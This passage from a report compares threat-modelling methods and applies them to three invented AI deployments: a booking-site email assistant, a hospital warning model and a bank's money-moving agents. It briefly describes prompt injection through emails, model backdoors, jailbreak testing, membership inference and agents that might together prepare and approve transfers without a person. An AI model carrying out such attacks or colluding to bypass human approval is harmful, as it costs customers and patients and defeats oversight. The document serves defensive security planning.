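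Sources disagree most sharply over whether OCTAVE suits large organisations. Shevchenko and colleagues describe only OCTAVE and VAST as "explicitly designed to be scalable". ThreatModeler says that OCTAVE "does not scale well for large organizations", that Trike is also hard to scale, and that VAST is ideal for enterprises. Both sides have an interest, since Shevchenko's institute created OCTAVE and ThreatModeler sells the software behind VAST.

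They also seem to mean different things by scale. The institute designed OCTAVE to assess one large organisation, while ThreatModeler is talking about thousands of separate threat models. If an Allegro assessment took three days, a company with 500 applications would need 1,500 working days, or nearly seven years of one team's time. ThreatModeler is probably right about that use, but neither side offers any measurements.

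Sources also disagree about agile projects. Shevchenko and colleagues write that all 12 methods can work in them. Beyer calls PASTA "heavyweight", and Shevchenko, Frye and Woody consider Trike, VAST and Persona non Grata a better fit than some of the others. UcedaVélez says that his firm's platform can create a first PASTA threat model in under two hours. That may be enough time to fill in a template, but hardly enough for testers to try out the attacks in stage 6. An agile team could go through all seven stages once a year and, in between, repeat only the stages that a change affects.

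People who publish comparisons choose which methods and criteria to include. UcedaVélez's table has columns for business context and attack validation, which are PASTA's strengths, and leaves out LINDDUN and Trike. Beyer criticises OCTAVE and Allegro together as "workshop-heavy", although one person can carry out Allegro without workshops. IriusRisk's *5 proven Threat Modeling methodologies (and when to use each one)* includes MAESTRO, although the evidence for it so far consists mostly of demonstrations.

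*A Comparative Analysis of Threat Modelling Methods* (2024), a peer-reviewed chapter by Naik, Jenkins and colleagues, describes six methods in ten pages and compares their strengths and limitations. It includes DREAD, which only scores threats, and omits Trike. Naik and colleagues, who have no obvious product to promote, reasonably advise experts to choose a method according to the organisation's own security problems. But comparing descriptions can't show which method would find more threats, and nearly all the published rankings have this weakness. Shevchenko, Frye and Woody did cite a few trials, including the student study of STRIDE, but no study had covered all 12 methods.

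There is more agreement about combining methods. Shevchenko, Frye and Woody found that none of the machinery and vehicle case studies they reviewed relied on a single method, and that combinations seemed to work better. They recommend PASTA as the base. A project team would look for supplier dependencies in stage 2, apply the threat categories of STRIDE and LINDDUN in stage 4, and use the countermeasures from both in stage 7.

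They also add failure mode and effects analysis to stage 4, but only for hardware. A team could apply it to the model as well, as Mauri and Damiani do. PASTA would then cover the agent that pays too readily.

*Threat Modelling in Virtual Assistant Hub Devices* (2024) compares five approaches and recommends STRIDE with LINDDUN GO for manufacturers on tight deadlines. The pairing also makes sense for AI systems, because a team can use the same diagram for both methods and they cover different kinds of harm.

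### What organisations do in practice

Organisations often use only parts of a method. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations in fields such as finance, transport and energy. The specialists mentioned STRIDE most often, partly because it is easy to explain and has more training material. But their teams didn't necessarily use its table matching threats to elements, and they used methods such as PASTA only when needed. Several participants thought the exact method mattered much less than getting developers to think about security at all.

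Threat modelling was mostly a one-time activity. Participants agreed that teams should repeat it, but the security specialists were busy with a backlog of high-risk applications already in use. Whether anyone acted on the results usually depended on the developers and their product owner. None of the organisations had software that started a new review when a system changed, and one participant worried that automation could create ten thousand tickets at once. The claims assistant changes 66 times a year, so a one-time threat model of it could be out of date within a week.

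Participants also described a case relevant to companies buying AI, in which an organisation did its threat modelling while still deciding on a purchase, and this later prevented a ransomware attack.

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts, and most participants were advocates of threat modelling, so practice elsewhere is probably worse. The interviews ended in February 2023, too early to show how organisations handle AI agents.

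The people who build models may know even less about attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes two earlier interview studies. Kumar and colleagues spoke to 28 organisations and found that most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues found little awareness of security and privacy threats among 72 participants, because getting the system to work came first. A security specialist may run a good STRIDE session without understanding the model, and the engineer who understands it may not think about attackers, so the company needs both in the session, whichever method it picks.

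### Three plans

Here is how the methods could fit three invented projects. The plans are the author's suggestions, and nobody has tested them.

| | Small team with a bought-in language model | Hospital training a model on patient records | Bank with agents that move money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, in order | One row of Trike's matrix; STRIDE; LINDDUN GO | OCTAVE Allegro; full LINDDUN; Mauri and Damiani's failure questions; STRIDE | OCTAVE; Trike's matrix; PASTA, with STRIDE and LINDDUN in stage 4 |
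| Added attack list | OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications | NIST's taxonomy; Microsoft's 2019 questions about training data | ATT&CK; ATLAS; MAESTRO's list of threats to agents |
| Review after | A new model version; an edited prompt; a new tool or data source | Retraining; a new source of records; use on a new group of patients; a request to erase data | A new agent, tool or model; an edited prompt; before any rise in a payment limit |

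### A small team with a bought-in model

Four developers run a booking site for holiday flats. They rent a language model through another firm's API to answer guests' emails, and they have two days for threat modelling.

The team should fill in the model's row of the Trike matrix first, because this is the easiest way to limit the damage from anything they miss. If the model is allowed to read only the booking of the guest who sent the e-mail, and to propose changes but not make them, instructions hidden in the e-mail could do much less harm.

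Next, the team applies STRIDE to the model and the flows into and out of it, and works through the OWASP list one heading at a time. The team shouldn't rely on an AI-specific method to cover that list, since the three that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried on a similar e-mail system each missed more than half of the applicable categories. The LINDDUN GO cards would take up much of the second day.

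The developers can't inspect the model's training data, so they can't rule out a backdoor. They can ask the supplier about its checks before signing, and stay on a fixed version of the model if the supplier allows it. For testing, *STRIDE-AI*, the 2026 method, recommends Garak, a tool that sends a model known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards). The developers could run it after every model update, though it won't reveal attacks that nobody has published.

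Wrong answers need monitoring, because they can occur without an attack. If 2% of the model's answers are wrong and someone checks 50 a week, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong answer in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. A rarer fault could go unnoticed for months, so a person should still approve refunds and cancellations.

### A hospital that trains on patient records

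A hospital trains a model on past records to warn nurses when a patient is likely to get worse overnight. The main dangers are a leak of patient data and a missed warning, and either can happen without an intruder.

The hospital starts with OCTAVE Allegro because patient records tend to spread to many places. The list of containers might include a research laptop, the firm that labels the data and the computers used for training. The hospital then applies the full version of LINDDUN to a diagram that labels the model weights as personal data. Mauri and Damiani's questions about how each asset could fail should help the team identify missed warnings as a possible failure, and STRIDE covers the surrounding software.

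The hospital also needs a way to rank the threats it finds. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on rating AI risks, points out that Mauri and Damiani's method doesn't score severity. Allegro has scores, but they can understate a deadly risk, so the team should put any threat that could kill a patient at the top, whatever its score.

LINDDUN can lead the team to consider membership inference, but only a test can show how much this model leaks. Before each release, testers could try the attack on equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training set. Random guesses would be right half the time, but an attack that is right 52% of the time could still identify a few unusual patients almost every time, so the testers should also check the guesses that the attack makes with the most confidence. Differentially private training would reduce the leak, but it would also make the model less accurate,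 which could mean more missed warnings here, so doctors and nurses should have a say in whether to use it.

Once the model is in use, the hospital should monitor its mistakes separately for different groups of patients. Suppose it misses 20% of the dialysis patients who get worse and 4% of the other patients who get worse. If dialysis patients make up 5% of all patients who get worse, the overall miss rate is 4.8%, which doesn't show the much higher rate among dialysis patients.

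The hospital can also limit its reliance on the model by using warnings to add checks on patients, but never cancelling a routine check because there was no warning. A missed warning then leaves the patient no worse off than before, as long as nurses don't start skipping checks when the model gives no warning. Managers should monitor that too.

### A bank whose agents move money

A bank has ten AI agents that read customers' messages, prepare transfers and check one another's work. Its existing risk assessment may already cover the OCTAVE step, which leaves more time to examine the agents' permissions.

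Each agent gets its own row in Trike's matrix. The team should also work out each agent's authority, which Beyer uses to mean everything the agent could cause. An agent that is allowed to send up to €1,000 at a time, 2,000 times a day, has authority over €2 million a day. With ten agents, the team should check all 45 pairs to see whether any two agents could together prepare and approve a transfer without a person or a third agent.

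In stage 4 of PASTA, the team should look for threats in its own diagram before consulting lists of known attacks. *ISADM* (2025), a method for modelling real-world attackers, uses this order. It applies STRIDE to the diagram, identifies groups that attack financial firms, and matches their techniques in ATT&CK to the STRIDE threats. This way, the team examines every part of its system, including parts that no known group has attacked yet. ATLAS adds techniques against models, and the MAESTRO list adds threats to the agents.

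In stage 6 of PASTA, testers should attack a copy of the whole system, including the messages between agents. If an agent examines photos of identity documents, testers could alter some of the photos with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which *STRIDE-AI* recommends for this kind of test. Changing the model could make the results obsolete.

Even after all this, the bank can't be sure how often a new attack would succeed, or what the agents might do wrong without one. It can limit the loss anyway, if the payment service caps the total that all the agents may send in an hour and no agent can change the cap:

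maximum loss = hourly cap × hours until somebody stops the agents

If the bank can bear a loss of €100,000 and takes four hours to notice a problem and stop the agents, the cap should be €25,000 an hour. If better monitoring cut the four hours to one, the cap could rise to €100,000 an hour. The calculation is the same whether the loss comes from an injected instruction, a poisoned model or bad judgement, so the bank doesn't have to foresee the cause.

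The cap does little to prevent losses too small to set off an alarm. An agent that wrongly sends €200 a day would cost the bank €73,000 a year without coming near the cap, so people also need to recheck a random sample of transfers.
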